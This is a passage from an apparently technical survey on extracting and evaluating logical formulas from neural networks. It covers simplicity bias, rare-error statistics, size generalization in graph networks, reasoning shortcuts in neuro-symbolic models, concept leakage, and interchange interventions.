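When concepts depend on each other, it is also hard to tell which ones a network uses. Georgiev and colleagues write that the network learns to use ¬V to reinforce its decision that a node is unvisited. But in their graphs V is false whenever N is false, so a head that ignored V could give exactly the same outputs. Testing the head with V true and N false, a combination that never occurs in those graphs, would help to show whether it uses V.

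### When a preference for simple formulas helps

Since many functions fit the data, every extraction method needs a way to choose between them. A truth-table method treats missing combinations as false. Pruning a concept means assuming it makes no difference, so missing combinations take the values of similar ones. For example, ¬C ∧ ¬P, the formula for an uncoloured node, determines the output for 32 of the 128 colouring combinations.

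Barbiero and colleagues justify their preference for few concepts by citing research in philosophy, psychology and decision-making on people's bias towards simple hypotheses. This is a good reason to expect readers to like short formulas, but whether they are also more likely to be correct depends on the task.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* using true/false functions of seven inputs, the same number as the colouring concepts. They trained each network until it was right on 64 of the 128 input combinations, then tested it on the other 64. The training half fits 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19. A function picked at random from these does no better than chance on the other half, because for any unseen combination half of the functions output true and half output false.

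The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple. To find out why, Mingard and colleagues sampled random weights 100 million times and recorded which functions the untrained networks computed. Individual simple functions came up far more often than individual complex ones. Complexity here is roughly how hard it is to compress the list of a function's 128 outputs. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows as about 2^*K*, while the probability of any one of them falls as about 2^(−*K*). The two effects cancel, so simple functions aren't rare in the sample even though complex ones are far more numerous.

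Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. The new networks still fitted the training half perfectly but made many more errors on simple targets, which is good evidence that the bias caused the earlier success. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly. The strongly biased networks also tended to learn functions simpler than the target.

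A counting argument explains why a good fit is more convincing for a simple formula. Only 226 functions of seven concepts depend on two concepts or fewer, out of 2^128 ≈ 3 × 10^38 functions in total. Suppose an analyst fixes a set of *s* candidate functions in advance and finds one that is right on *n* independent examples. A classic bound, which Mingard and colleagues use in their analysis, limits its error rate on new examples from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ,

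error rate ≤ (ln *s* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit on the error rate is 0.8% for the 226 simple functions and 9.2% for the full set. This limit holds only for new examples from the same source, so it does not limit errors on combinations that the source never produces.

### When simplicity misleads

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied what networks learn about such combinations. One of their examples is a majority vote among three people, with yes as 1 and no as −1. The outcome is

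(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

The largest product has three variables, so this function has degree 3. Now suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in the training data. Six of the eight combinations remain, and a function of degree 2 fits them equally well:

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

If voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, the majority function gives −1 and the simpler function gives +1. Taking positive values as true, the simpler function amounts to (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃, so a yes from voter 3 overrules the other two. The correct formula, (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃), is longer.

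Abbe and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, three simplified types of network learn the function with the least weight on high-degree products. In experiments, transformers that could attend to any input showed the same tendency. Very large learning rates and some other architectures weakened it. These results show that a bias toward simple functions can reliably lead a network to learn the wrong one, but they don't establish what the output head of a graph network would do.

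In the voting example, a truth-table method would treat the two missing combinations as false. That happens to be correct for a majority vote, so the method would find the right formula. But if the network had learned the degree-2 function, the formula would misdescribe the network. Model accuracy, formula accuracy and fidelity would still all be 100% on data without the missing combinations.

Breadth-first search has the same problem, since N is shorter than V ∨ N but fails at the starting node. The choice of notation also affects the score, because XOR rules are very long in disjunctive normal form and a preference for short formulas penalizes them heavily.

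Knowledge of the task can provide a better criterion than length. A majority vote treats all voters alike, whereas (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃ gives voter 3 a special role. Abbe and colleagues found that adding a penalty based on such symmetries can reduce the bias towards low degree where it is unwanted, but this requires knowing the symmetry beforehand. Agreement between training runs is not enough to show that a formula is correct, because networks with the same bias can all make the same mistake. Disagreement, such as the low consistency of the bird formulas across folds, is more informative because it shows that the data allow several answers.

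### Rare errors and perfect scores

Even a combination that occurs in the data can be too rare to change the score much. A formula that is wrong on one case in a thousand loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. On graphs with 100 nodes, the accuracy of the regularised colouring formulas had a standard deviation of 0.59 points over five training runs. If two kinds of formula both varied this much, it would take about 280 runs of each for a difference of 0.1 points to reach two standard errors.

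It takes less work to apply two formulas to the same concept values and inspect the cases where they disagree. Computing accuracy separately for each combination of concept values also helps. If there are ten combinations and a formula is wrong only on the rarest, its accuracy averaged over the combinations is 90%, even if its accuracy averaged over the cases is 99.9%.

A formula with a perfect score can also make rare errors. If its error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* tests without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 error-free tests, for example, an error rate of 0.1% is still possible. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety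 signals* traces its first discussion in medicine to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and stresses that "zero events detected" does not mean that a treatment never causes the effect.

The rule requires independent tests, but nodes in the same graph are not independent. They share edges and a starting node, neighbours often receive the same colours as input, and each step builds on the result of the last. An unusual situation may cause errors at many nodes in one graph and be absent from another, so that none of the second graph's nodes test for it.

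For breadth-first search, Georgiev and colleagues tested on 70 graphs of each larger size, ten from each of seven types. The 70 graphs with 100 nodes have 7,000 nodes in total. If the nodes were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3/7,000, or 0.04%. If only the graphs are independent, the limit is 3/70, so up to 4.3% of graphs could contain an error. For any single type, with only ten graphs, the exact limit is 26%. The five training runs add no further tests because they all produced the same formulas.

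If the true concept values are known and determine the output, a formula is either always right or always wrong on a given combination of values, so one test per combination is enough. Testing a common combination thousands of times adds no information, so the useful figure is the number of different combinations tested.

### Larger graphs as evidence

Georgiev and colleagues emphasise that their rules also work on graphs five times as large as the training graphs. Larger graphs require longer runs, which give errors more time to accumulate, so this result is evidence about the whole network, but it is much weaker evidence about the formulas.

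Each node in the colouring graphs has exactly five neighbours, regardless of graph size. A node's concepts depend only on its own state and its neighbours, so a graph with 100 nodes offers essentially the same local situations as one with 20. Georgiev and colleagues do not list the combinations that occur at each size, but this set-up suggests that larger graphs add few new ones. Rare combinations have more chances to appear in a graph with more nodes, but using more small graphs would have a similar effect.

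Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, found that size alone does not make large graphs difficult. They define a node's pattern as the information available to a graph network about that node after a given number of layers, built from the node's own features and its neighbours' patterns. In a graph without node features, the pattern after one layer is the number of neighbours. They proved that if the large graphs contain patterns missing from the small ones, some network solves the task on the small graphs but fails on the large ones. For example, a network can count edges correctly up to the highest number of neighbours in its training data and give wrong answers beyond that. In their experiments, networks tended to learn such solutions, and results on large graphs got worse as the patterns in the large graphs diverged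 from those in the small ones.

The colouring experiment avoids much of this difficulty by keeping the number of neighbours fixed. The comparison is not exact, because the random priorities make most full patterns unique. Yehudai and colleagues also studied networks that add up the messages from neighbours, whereas Georgiev and colleagues used the largest value, which is less sensitive to the number of neighbours.

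The graphs for breadth-first search do change with size. In one type of random graph, the average number of neighbours rises from about 4 at 20 nodes to about 7 at 100. The extractor then has to detect a visited neighbour among more candidates, and the perfect scores are good evidence that it can. But the formula receives only the same three combinations of V and N.

Larger graphs can raise the accuracy of a wrong formula. Without self-edges, formula N makes one error per search if each step starts from the correct marks. In a chain of *n* nodes, a search from one end takes *n* − 1 steps, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) cases, one for each node at each step. The accuracy of N is therefore 99.74% for 20 nodes and 99.99% for 100.

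A small graph designed to expose an error can be a much harder test. In one of the five regularised colouring runs, the formula for colour 2 had an extra term that was true for a node with priority that has a neighbour of colour 4 but none of colour 2 or 3. This error had almost no effect on the average score for graphs of 100 nodes, but a graph of five nodes exposes it. Four of the nodes are all connected to one another. The fifth has the lowest priority of all and is connected only to the lowest-priority node of the four. The four nodes take colours 1 to 4 in order of priority. The fifth node's only neighbour then has colour 4, so the fifth should take colour 1, but it satisfies the formulas for both colour 1 and colour 2.

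### Fitting to correct labels or to network outputs

Whether a formula is wrong also depends on what it should describe. Georgiev and colleagues fitted their formulas to the correct labels, while Barbiero and colleagues used truth tables containing the network's own outputs. These two targets lead to different formulas wherever the network makes a systematic mistake.

Suppose a network runs breadth-first search on graphs without self-edges, and the combination of V without N makes up 0.1% of the cases. The extractor makes no errors, but the output head wrongly marks these nodes as unvisited. An exact fit to each target gives the following results:

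| Fitted to | Formula | Formula accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | V ∨ N | 100% | 99.9% |
| Network outputs | N | 99.9% | 100% |

Both formulas score highly on both measures, although V ∨ N correctly describes only breadth-first search and N correctly describes only the network.

A formula fitted to labels provides little information about the output head. If the trained head were replaced with one that gives arbitrary outputs, while the extractor and selected concepts were kept, the labels and concept values would stay the same, and so would the fitted formula and its accuracy. Formula accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a head that follows the formula from one that doesn't. Model accuracy would reveal the change, but only for the combinations of concept values in the test data.

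Fitting a formula to a network's outputs largely guarantees high fidelity on the data used for fitting, because the truth table already contains the network's answers. Fidelity on new inputs, particularly ones with rare combinations of concepts, is more informative.

### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

Even when the target is clearly the network, measures of how well an explanation describes it can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined explanations of single predictions that either give each input feature a score or select a few features as important. They compared three common criteria:

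- **Infidelity** measures how far the feature scores are from the actual changes in the model's output when the inputs change. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the drop in the model's output when only the selected features remain. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop when the selected features are removed. Higher is better.

Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four yes/no features and an output of 20 when all four are true. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They scored three explanations, each ranking a different pair of features highest.

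| Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best under each criterion. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone decides what to claim about the model, which changed inputs to compare, and how to combine the results. The right choices depend on what the explanation is for. In their view, the criteria do not disagree because some measure the same thing less accurately.

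Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, while correcting one of the listed factors would lower it by at most 3. A logical formula could at least show the interaction as an AND, which a list of separate scores does not show.

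Shanklin and colleagues do not cover formulas for a whole class, but scoring one involves similar choices: which combinations to test, whether to compare the formula with labels or outputs, and how to average. The averaging method alone can reverse the ranking of two formulas. Suppose there are 96 reachable combinations. Formula A is wrong on ten rare combinations that together make up 0.1% of cases, and formula B is wrong on one combination that makes up 1%. Averaged over cases, A scores 99.9% and B 99.0%. Averaged over combinations, A scores 89.6% and B 99.0%. Someone who wants to predict typical outputs should prefer A. For someone who wants to state the algorithm, both formulas are wrong, but B needs only one correction.

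## When learned concepts do not mean what their names say

The formula V ∨ N is the correct rule for breadth-first search, but it misdescribes a network whose concept V does not track whether the search has visited a node. Much of the research on this problem concerns neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network predicts concepts and logical rules turn them into an output. Concept labels are expensive, so researchers often train these models on output labels alone.

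*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". During training, the concept *red light* may become true for pedestrians as well as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so the stop-or-go labels cannot correct the mistake. Engineers might later add an exception that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. If the concept *pedestrian* stays false when someone is on the road, the car will then drive on in an emergency.

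A model has taken a reasoning shortcut if it fits the labels as well as possible but uses the wrong concepts. In this example, the formula is correct because people wrote it, and its accuracy is 100%. According to Marconato and colleagues, four things determine whether such shortcuts exist: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the loss. They consider preventing shortcuts without extensive annotation an open problem.

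### Learning the concepts and the rule together

The networks in the previous sections also learn their rule. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extended the theory to this case. They describe a trained model by two maps:

- **α** goes from the true concept values *g* to the values *c* that the network assigns. It averages the extractor's output over all inputs with the same true values, such as all handwritten versions of a 3.
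- **β** goes from concept values to labels. It is the output head, applied to exact values such as 0 and 1.

Let β* be the correct rule. Ideally, α leaves every value unchanged and β equals β*, but that is stricter than necessary. Suppose a network for breadth-first search has a concept A that is true when the node has *not* been visited and a concept B that is true when it has a visited neighbour. If the head computes ¬A ∨ B, a reader who works out what A and B mean recovers V ∨ N. A model therefore has the intended semantics if

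α(*g*) = ψ(P*g*) and β(*c*) = β*(P⁻¹ψ⁻¹(*c*))

where P puts the concepts in a different order and ψ relabels the values of each concept separately, for instance by swapping true and false. The head has to undo both changes before it applies the correct rule.

Suppose that A is true whenever V ∨ N is true, B is always false, and the head outputs A. Every output is correct, but A combines two concepts that renaming cannot separate. This is a joint reasoning shortcut, in which the model fits the labels optimally but its concepts, its rule, or both lack the intended semantics.

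### Odd and even digits

In an example from Bortolotti and colleagues, a network sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The ground-truth concepts are the two digits, each represented as one concept with ten possible values or as ten yes/no concepts of which exactly one is true. The training data contain every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one.

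A network can fit these data by extracting only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtracting the second result from the first:

| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | even | 0 |
| odd | odd | even | 0 |
| odd | even | odd | 1 |
| even | odd (not in training) | odd | −1 |

If the label for "odd" is 1, the difference is right for all training pairs and wrong for every pair in the unseen order. A truth-table method would extract O₁ ∧ ¬O₂ from this network, where O₁ means "the first digit is odd" and O₂ means "the second digit is odd". The correct rule is (O₁ ∧ ¬O₂) ∨ (¬O₁ ∧ O₂).

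Whether a network that extracts parity has taken a shortcut depends on which concepts one wants it to have. By the definition above, it has taken one even if it combines the parities correctly, because the true concepts are the digits. This would matter if someone reused the concepts to predict the sum itself. One could also argue that parity is a sensible concept for this task. If an analyst notices that the values follow parity and names them accordingly, the extractor is fine and only the rule is wrong.

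### Counting the shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues count the deterministic joint shortcuts, in which α and β assign exactly one value to each input:

number of shortcuts = Σ_(α, β) 1{β(α(*g*)) = β*(*g*) for every *g* in the data} − C

The sum runs over all pairs of maps, and 1{…} is 1 if the pair predicts every label in the data correctly and 0 otherwise. C is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. For *k* yes/no concepts, C = *k*! · 2^*k*, because there are *k*! ways to order them and each can be negated or not.

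The count is short enough to do by hand if only the digits 0, 1 and 2 occur, all pairs are in the data, and the same extractor processes both images. The extractor assigns one of three symbols to each digit. It must not give 1 the same symbol as 0 or 2, since their parities differ. That leaves 12 assignments:

- In six of them, all three digits have different symbols. The data then determine the head's output for all nine pairs of symbols, so these are the six correct solutions up to renaming.
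- In the other six, 0 and 2 share a symbol. The data contain only four of the nine symbol pairs, and the head can give either output for the other five. This makes 6 × 2^5 = 192 shortcuts.

The counting software used by Bortolotti and colleagues gives 384, exactly twice as many, which would make sense if it also counts versions that swap the two digits' positions. The table shows how the number grows. In the last column, solutions that differ only in symbols the extractor never produces count as one.

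| Digits | Shortcuts with the correct rule given | Shortcuts with a learned rule | Learned rule, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 0 to 3 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 0 to 5 | 2,980 | 4.5 × 10^11 | 17,400 |
| 0 to 7 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 4.2 million |

The published ranges are one digit longer (such as 0 to 3 for the top row), but a hand count gives these figures only for the ranges shown here. Most of the very large numbers in the third column come from outputs for unused symbols. The last column is a better measure of how many different explanations fit the data. In the bottom row, it is still 16 times as large as the column for a given rule.

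### When labels are enough to determine the concepts

The identifiability theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues gives conditions under which training on labels alone must produce the right concepts and the right rule. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, then every model that fits the labels optimally has the intended semantics, provided that three assumptions hold:

- Each input determines its true concept values. An illegible digit would violate this.
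- The true concept values determine the label, so there is no label noise.
- The head gains nothing from uncertainty about the concepts. If two concept combinations lead to different labels, a mixture of them never gives a more confident prediction than the more confident of the two.

The third assumption extends the result from deterministic shortcuts to all others. Suppose an extractor mixes a correct assignment of concepts with a wrong one. If it uses the wrong assignment for some inputs, those inputs get wrong labels. If it spreads its probability over both assignments for a single input, the head gives the correct label a probability below one, and the fit is not optimal. This step requires the head's confidence to be strictly lower for the mixture, which is slightly stronger than the published assumption. Models based on probabilistic logic satisfy the assumption. An ordinary concept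 bottleneck with a linear head satisfies it only if the head's weights give one label a probability near one for every exact combination of concepts.

Predicting the sum of two digits has no joint shortcuts if the network processes the digits separately and the data contain all pairs. Replacing one digit with another always changes the sum, so no two digits can share a symbol. If the task is to predict parity instead, replacing a 3 with a 7 doesn't change the answer, so those two digits can share one. Yes/no outputs generally carry little information about the concepts behind them, which is a disadvantage for the formulas in this field.

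The theorem is most useful for designed tasks, because checking for shortcuts requires knowing the true concepts and the correct rule. With hospital records, both may be unknown. The theorem also applies to optimal models, which training in practice only approximates.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study the simpler case where the rules are given. They wrote a program that checks whether the rules leave only one assignment of concepts, and proved that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. In one of their examples, four network outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3. The outputs for 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the outputs for 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both conditions, but only one is correct.

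Their analysis mostly assumes that each output stands for a different digit, which can hide shortcuts. Another of their examples uses the digits 0 to 4 and the conditions 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The correct assignment is the only one-to-one assignment that satisfies all four, but a network could also satisfy them by interpreting both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Networks do merge concepts this way in practice.

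### Experiments with digits and rendered objects

Bortolotti and colleagues trained six kinds of model on addition and parity, this time with all pairs of digits in the training data. None of the models in the table had concept labels. DeepProbLog received the correct rule, and the others had to learn one. Deep Symbolic Learning learns the rule as a truth table, DPL* is a version of Deep Symbolic Learning that uses probabilistic logic, and bears* combines several extractors with one head. SENN, a self-explaining network that also learns to reconstruct its input, does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

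The researchers matched each learned symbol to the digit it fitted best, then scored the concepts under that matching. They scored the head by feeding it the true digits under the same matching. The figures are F1 scores in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Addition: label | Addition: concepts | Addition: head | Parity: label | Parity: concepts | Parity: head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
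| DeepProbLog | 98 | 99 | – | 99 | 43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 98 | 99 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 7 | 52 |
| DPL* | 91 | 92 | 90 | 99 | 7 | 50 |
| bears* | 76 | 87 | 67 | 99 | 30 | 36 |
| SENN | 97 | 80 | 75 | 99 | 49 | 53 |

On addition, most models learned good concepts and a good rule. On parity, they predicted the labels just as well, but their concepts were poor and their heads did about as well as guessing or worse. DeepProbLog's concept score on parity was only 43%, even though it had the correct rule from the start.

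Some models apparently reduced the digits to parity, as in the example. Deep Symbolic Learning had a concept accuracy of 20% and DPL* of 22%, which is about what an extractor with only two symbols would get, since it can match at most two of the ten digits. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to the networks' bias towards simple functions.

The results were no better on Clevr, a dataset of rendered scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. Formulas such as "a large cube and a large cylinder" define three classes. Three models reached 99% on the labels but only 19% to 25% on the concepts, and the two that had to learn the rule scored 1% on it.

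A variation on the addition task shows that the theorem's other conditions also matter. The concept bottleneck in the table was trained with a small entropy term. Without that term, the label score was still 98%, but the concept score fell to 74% and the head's score to 37%. Addition has no joint shortcuts, so the network must have violated one of the other conditions. Its fit was not quite optimal, and an ordinary bottleneck is not guaranteed to satisfy the assumption about uncertainty.

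### What concept labels fix

The obvious remedy is to train on concept labels as well, as Georgiev and colleagues did. Their task has two yes/no concepts, so there are 4^4 = 256 possible maps α and 2^4 = 16 possible maps β. Of the 4,096 pairs, 216 give the output V ∨ N for all four combinations of true values, but only 8 have the intended semantics. If the training data contain all four combinations with their concept labels, only the correct pair fits perfectly. With self-edges, however, V ∨ N and N both still fit as heads.

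Concept labels thus determine α on the inputs they cover, but β can still be wrong when the concepts are correct, because the head can use one concept in place of another whenever the two are correlated. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this with a concept bottleneck trained on the digit pairs from the earlier example, which include no even digit followed by an odd one. They added concept labels in some runs and, in others, trained the head directly on true digits and their correct labels ("rule training" in the table). The figures are again F1 scores in percent.

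| Concept labels | Rule training | Seen order: label | Seen order: head | Unseen order: label | Unseen order: head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 99 | 55 | 1 | 47 |
| no | yes | 99 | 56 | 1 | 58 |
| yes | no | 97 | 88 | 40 | 31 |
| yes | yes | 97 | 95 | 97 | 69 |

Without concept labels, the network was wrong about almost every pair in the unseen order, as expected if it had learned the subtraction shortcut. With concept labels alone, the score rose only to 40%, because the head had still learned a rule that failed on new pairs. Only concept labels and rule training together worked well. There are just 100 pairs of digits, so the rule training may have included the unseen order, which would make this success less surprising. The head's own score of 69% had a standard deviation of 27 points across runs.

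The researchers also tried three easier remedies. A reconstruction penalty makes the network rebuild the image from its concepts and some information about style, which should be harder if all odd digits share a symbol. An entropy term rewards the network for using all symbols about equally. Contrastive learning trains it to give the same concepts to cropped or blurred copies of an image. On the full parity task, none improved the scores for concepts or head beyond what concept labels achieved. Contrastive learning did stop the network from merging digits, but a network that gives each digit its own symbol can still assign the wrong symbols.

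### One labelled example per concept

Labelling every training example is often too expensive, but a few labels may be enough. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti et al., 2026) uses a single labelled image per concept, called an anchor. Its method, Soft-PNet, needs the correct rule in advance, so it addresses α but not β.

Suppose two images have the label "sum is 10". Nine pairs of digits fit, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), and the label favours none of them. Soft-PNet decides between them in three steps:

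1. It makes altered copies of each anchor, turns them into vectors and averages these to get a prototype for each digit.
2. It estimates the probability of each digit for a new image from the squared distances between the image's vector *z* and the prototypes *p*: P(digit *d*) = exp(−‖*z* − *p*_*d*‖²) / Σ_*e* exp(−‖*z* − *p*_*e*‖²).
3. It takes several digit pairs that fit the label, weights them by these probabilities and trains the network towards the weighted average.

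If the images look most like the anchors for 3 and 7, the pair (3, 7) gets the largest weight. The table compares Soft-PNet with two earlier methods. Soft grounding also searches among the pairs that fit the label, but without anchors. The prototype network uses anchors but needs a loss function designed for each task. In the sum task, the two digits in each training pair have the same parity, and those in each test pair have different parities. In the Sudoku task, the network classifies a 4 × 4 board of handwritten digits as valid or invalid. All figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs.

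| Task | Method | Digits | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Soft grounding | 27.3 | 5.1 |
| | Prototype network | 85.4 | 73.8 |
| | Soft-PNet | 96.4 | 93.0 |
| Sudoku | Soft grounding | 31.8 | 75.8 |
| | Prototype network | 98.8 | 91.2 |
| | Soft-PNet | 98.6 | 89.8 |

Both methods with anchors recognised the digits far better. On the sum task, the prototype network's digit accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points, which Galván-López and colleagues attribute to runs that learned shortcuts. On scenes of coloured shapes, the two methods were about equal, with the prototype network getting 91.5% of the concepts right and Soft-PNet 90.3%.

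It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the anchors. Galván-López and colleagues call removing the anchors the most damaging change in the Sudoku test, but this lowered digit accuracy only to 90.0%. Accuracy fell further, to 73.0%, when they kept the anchors but considered one candidate board instead of several.

In networks that learn their own rule, anchors could at best work as well as full concept labels, and they would not stop the head from learning subtraction.

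### Information between true and false

A concept can be predicted correctly in every case and still carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose a network predicts the concept *black wings* for 100 photographs of birds that all have black wings. The value is 0.9 for 60 photographs of one species and 0.7 for 40 of another. The head predicts the first species if the value is above 0.8 and the second otherwise. Concept accuracy is 100% because both values round to true, and model accuracy is also 100%. But a formula's only input is "black wings = true" in all 100 cases, so it gives the same answer each time and can match the network in at most 60.

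This is concept leakage: the head uses information in the concept's value that goes beyond the concept's meaning. In the truth table it appears as a collision, with different outputs in the same row. If row *r* contains *a*_*r* examples with a positive network output and *b*_*r* with a negative one, no formula over the rounded concepts can have a higher fidelity than

Σ_*r* max(*a*_*r*, *b*_*r*) / *n*

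where *n* is the total number of examples. An analyst can compute this limit before extracting a formula. If it is low, the network relies on something that rounding removes, or the extraction has dropped a concept that the head uses.

Margeloiu et al. and Mahinpei et al. separately reported leakage in concept bottleneck models in 2021. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a network that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept *young*. Leakage is hard to notice because it does not lower the network's accuracy and often raises it. The bird results of Vemuri et al., in which predicted concepts worked better than true ones, fit this pattern.

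Researchers have proposed several measures. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage through mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks if its predicted value reveals more about the label than its true value does:

I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label)

In the bird example, the true concept has the same value for every photograph, so it carries no information about the species. The predicted value determines the species completely, which amounts to 0.97 bits of information, but rounding it removes all of that information.

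The 2025 work with the basketball example measures leakage across all concepts. It adds concepts in order of how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. At each step, it compares how well the learned and true concepts predict the label, then averages the gaps where the learned concepts predict better. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tests another information-based measure, mainly on synthetic data. The measure detected the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information.

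Skirzyński and colleagues compared four designs, with one training run each. Their task leakage scores were 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.108 for a probabilistic bottleneck, and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. ECBM scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. A low leakage score can therefore mean either that the concepts are clean or that the network does not rely on them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* counts such direct connections from the input to the head as a form of leakage.

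The simplest remedy is to round the concepts before they reach the head. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this design a hard concept bottleneck. In the example above, the head could then no longer distinguish the two species, so the network would lose accuracy, but a formula could match it exactly. Rounding does not remove every form of leakage, because a network can still set an irrelevant concept to true or false as a signal. This would lower concept accuracy, though perhaps only slightly if the network did it rarely.

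Collisions must have been rare in the colouring networks of Georgiev and colleagues. The concept network and the formulas were both 99.71% accurate on 20-node graphs, so if both scores cover the same cases, the two agreed in at least 99.4% of them.

### Accuracy per concept and accuracy of whole combinations

Concept accuracy is usually averaged over individual values, but a formula needs the whole combination of values to be correct. If each of the seven colouring concepts is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all seven are right in 0.99^7 ≈ 93.2% of cases. Under the same assumptions, all 112 bird attributes would be right in about 32% of cases.

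The errors may be correlated. If each of the seven colouring concepts is 99% accurate, all seven are right in 93% of cases when their errors never coincide and in 99% when they always do. For Georgiev and colleagues' graphs with 100 nodes, average concept accuracy was 99.45%, so all seven must be right in between 96.2% and 99.45% of cases. Their formulas reached 98.93% accuracy, which is possible because errors in *has priority* tend to cause other errors at the same time, and because a wrong concept does not always change the output.

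Average accuracy can also hide a single bad concept. Six perfect concepts and one with an accuracy of 93% average 99%. A concept that is true in 1% of cases reaches 99% accuracy if the network always predicts "false". Reporting each concept's accuracy separately for true and false cases would reveal both problems. The share of fully correct combinations is also easy to compute when the true values are known.

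The Sudoku results show how misread digits lower board accuracy. A 4 × 4 board has 16 digits, and at Soft-PNet's digit accuracy of 98.6%, all 16 are right on about 80% of boards. A misread digit usually makes a valid board look invalid, but an invalid board usually still looks invalid. If half the boards are valid, board accuracy should therefore be about 90%, and it was measured at 89.8%. For the version without anchors, which recognised 90.0% of digits, the same calculation gives 59%, and the measured board accuracy was 59.9%.

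The results for soft grounding do not fit this calculation. It got 31.8% of digits right, so if its errors were independent, almost no valid board would look valid and board accuracy would be about 50%. Board accuracy was actually 75.8%, so the errors must have been consistent to some degree. For example, reading every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 leaves valid boards valid. Consistent concept errors are harder to notice than random ones because they can leave label accuracy unchanged.

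## Whether the network computes what the formula says

The rule for Kruskal's algorithm, M ∨ (L ∧ ¬J), is short because most of the computation happens earlier, when the concepts are computed. The concept extractor has to follow the order of the edge weights to set L (*lighter edges visited*) and keep track of connected nodes to set J (*both ends in the same set*). The formula only combines the results.

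A program can compute J by merging sets of connected nodes, as described earlier, or by searching the chosen edges for a path between the two ends of each new edge. Both methods give the same J for every edge at every step, so concept accuracy, formula accuracy and fidelity would also be the same. Georgiev and colleagues designed their extractor to keep track of sets, but these scores cannot show whether the trained extractor does so. To find out, an analyst has to change values inside the network and see what happens.

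### Two procedures for one function

Even a function as small as XOR can be computed in several ways. One procedure computes P = A ∨ B and Q = ¬(A ∧ B), then outputs P ∧ Q. Another computes R = A ∧ ¬B and S = ¬A ∧ B, then outputs R ∨ S.

| A | B | P | Q | R | S | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
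| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No test of inputs and outputs can tell these procedures apart. An interchange intervention can, because it changes an intermediate value:

1. Run the computation on one input, the source, and record the intermediate value.
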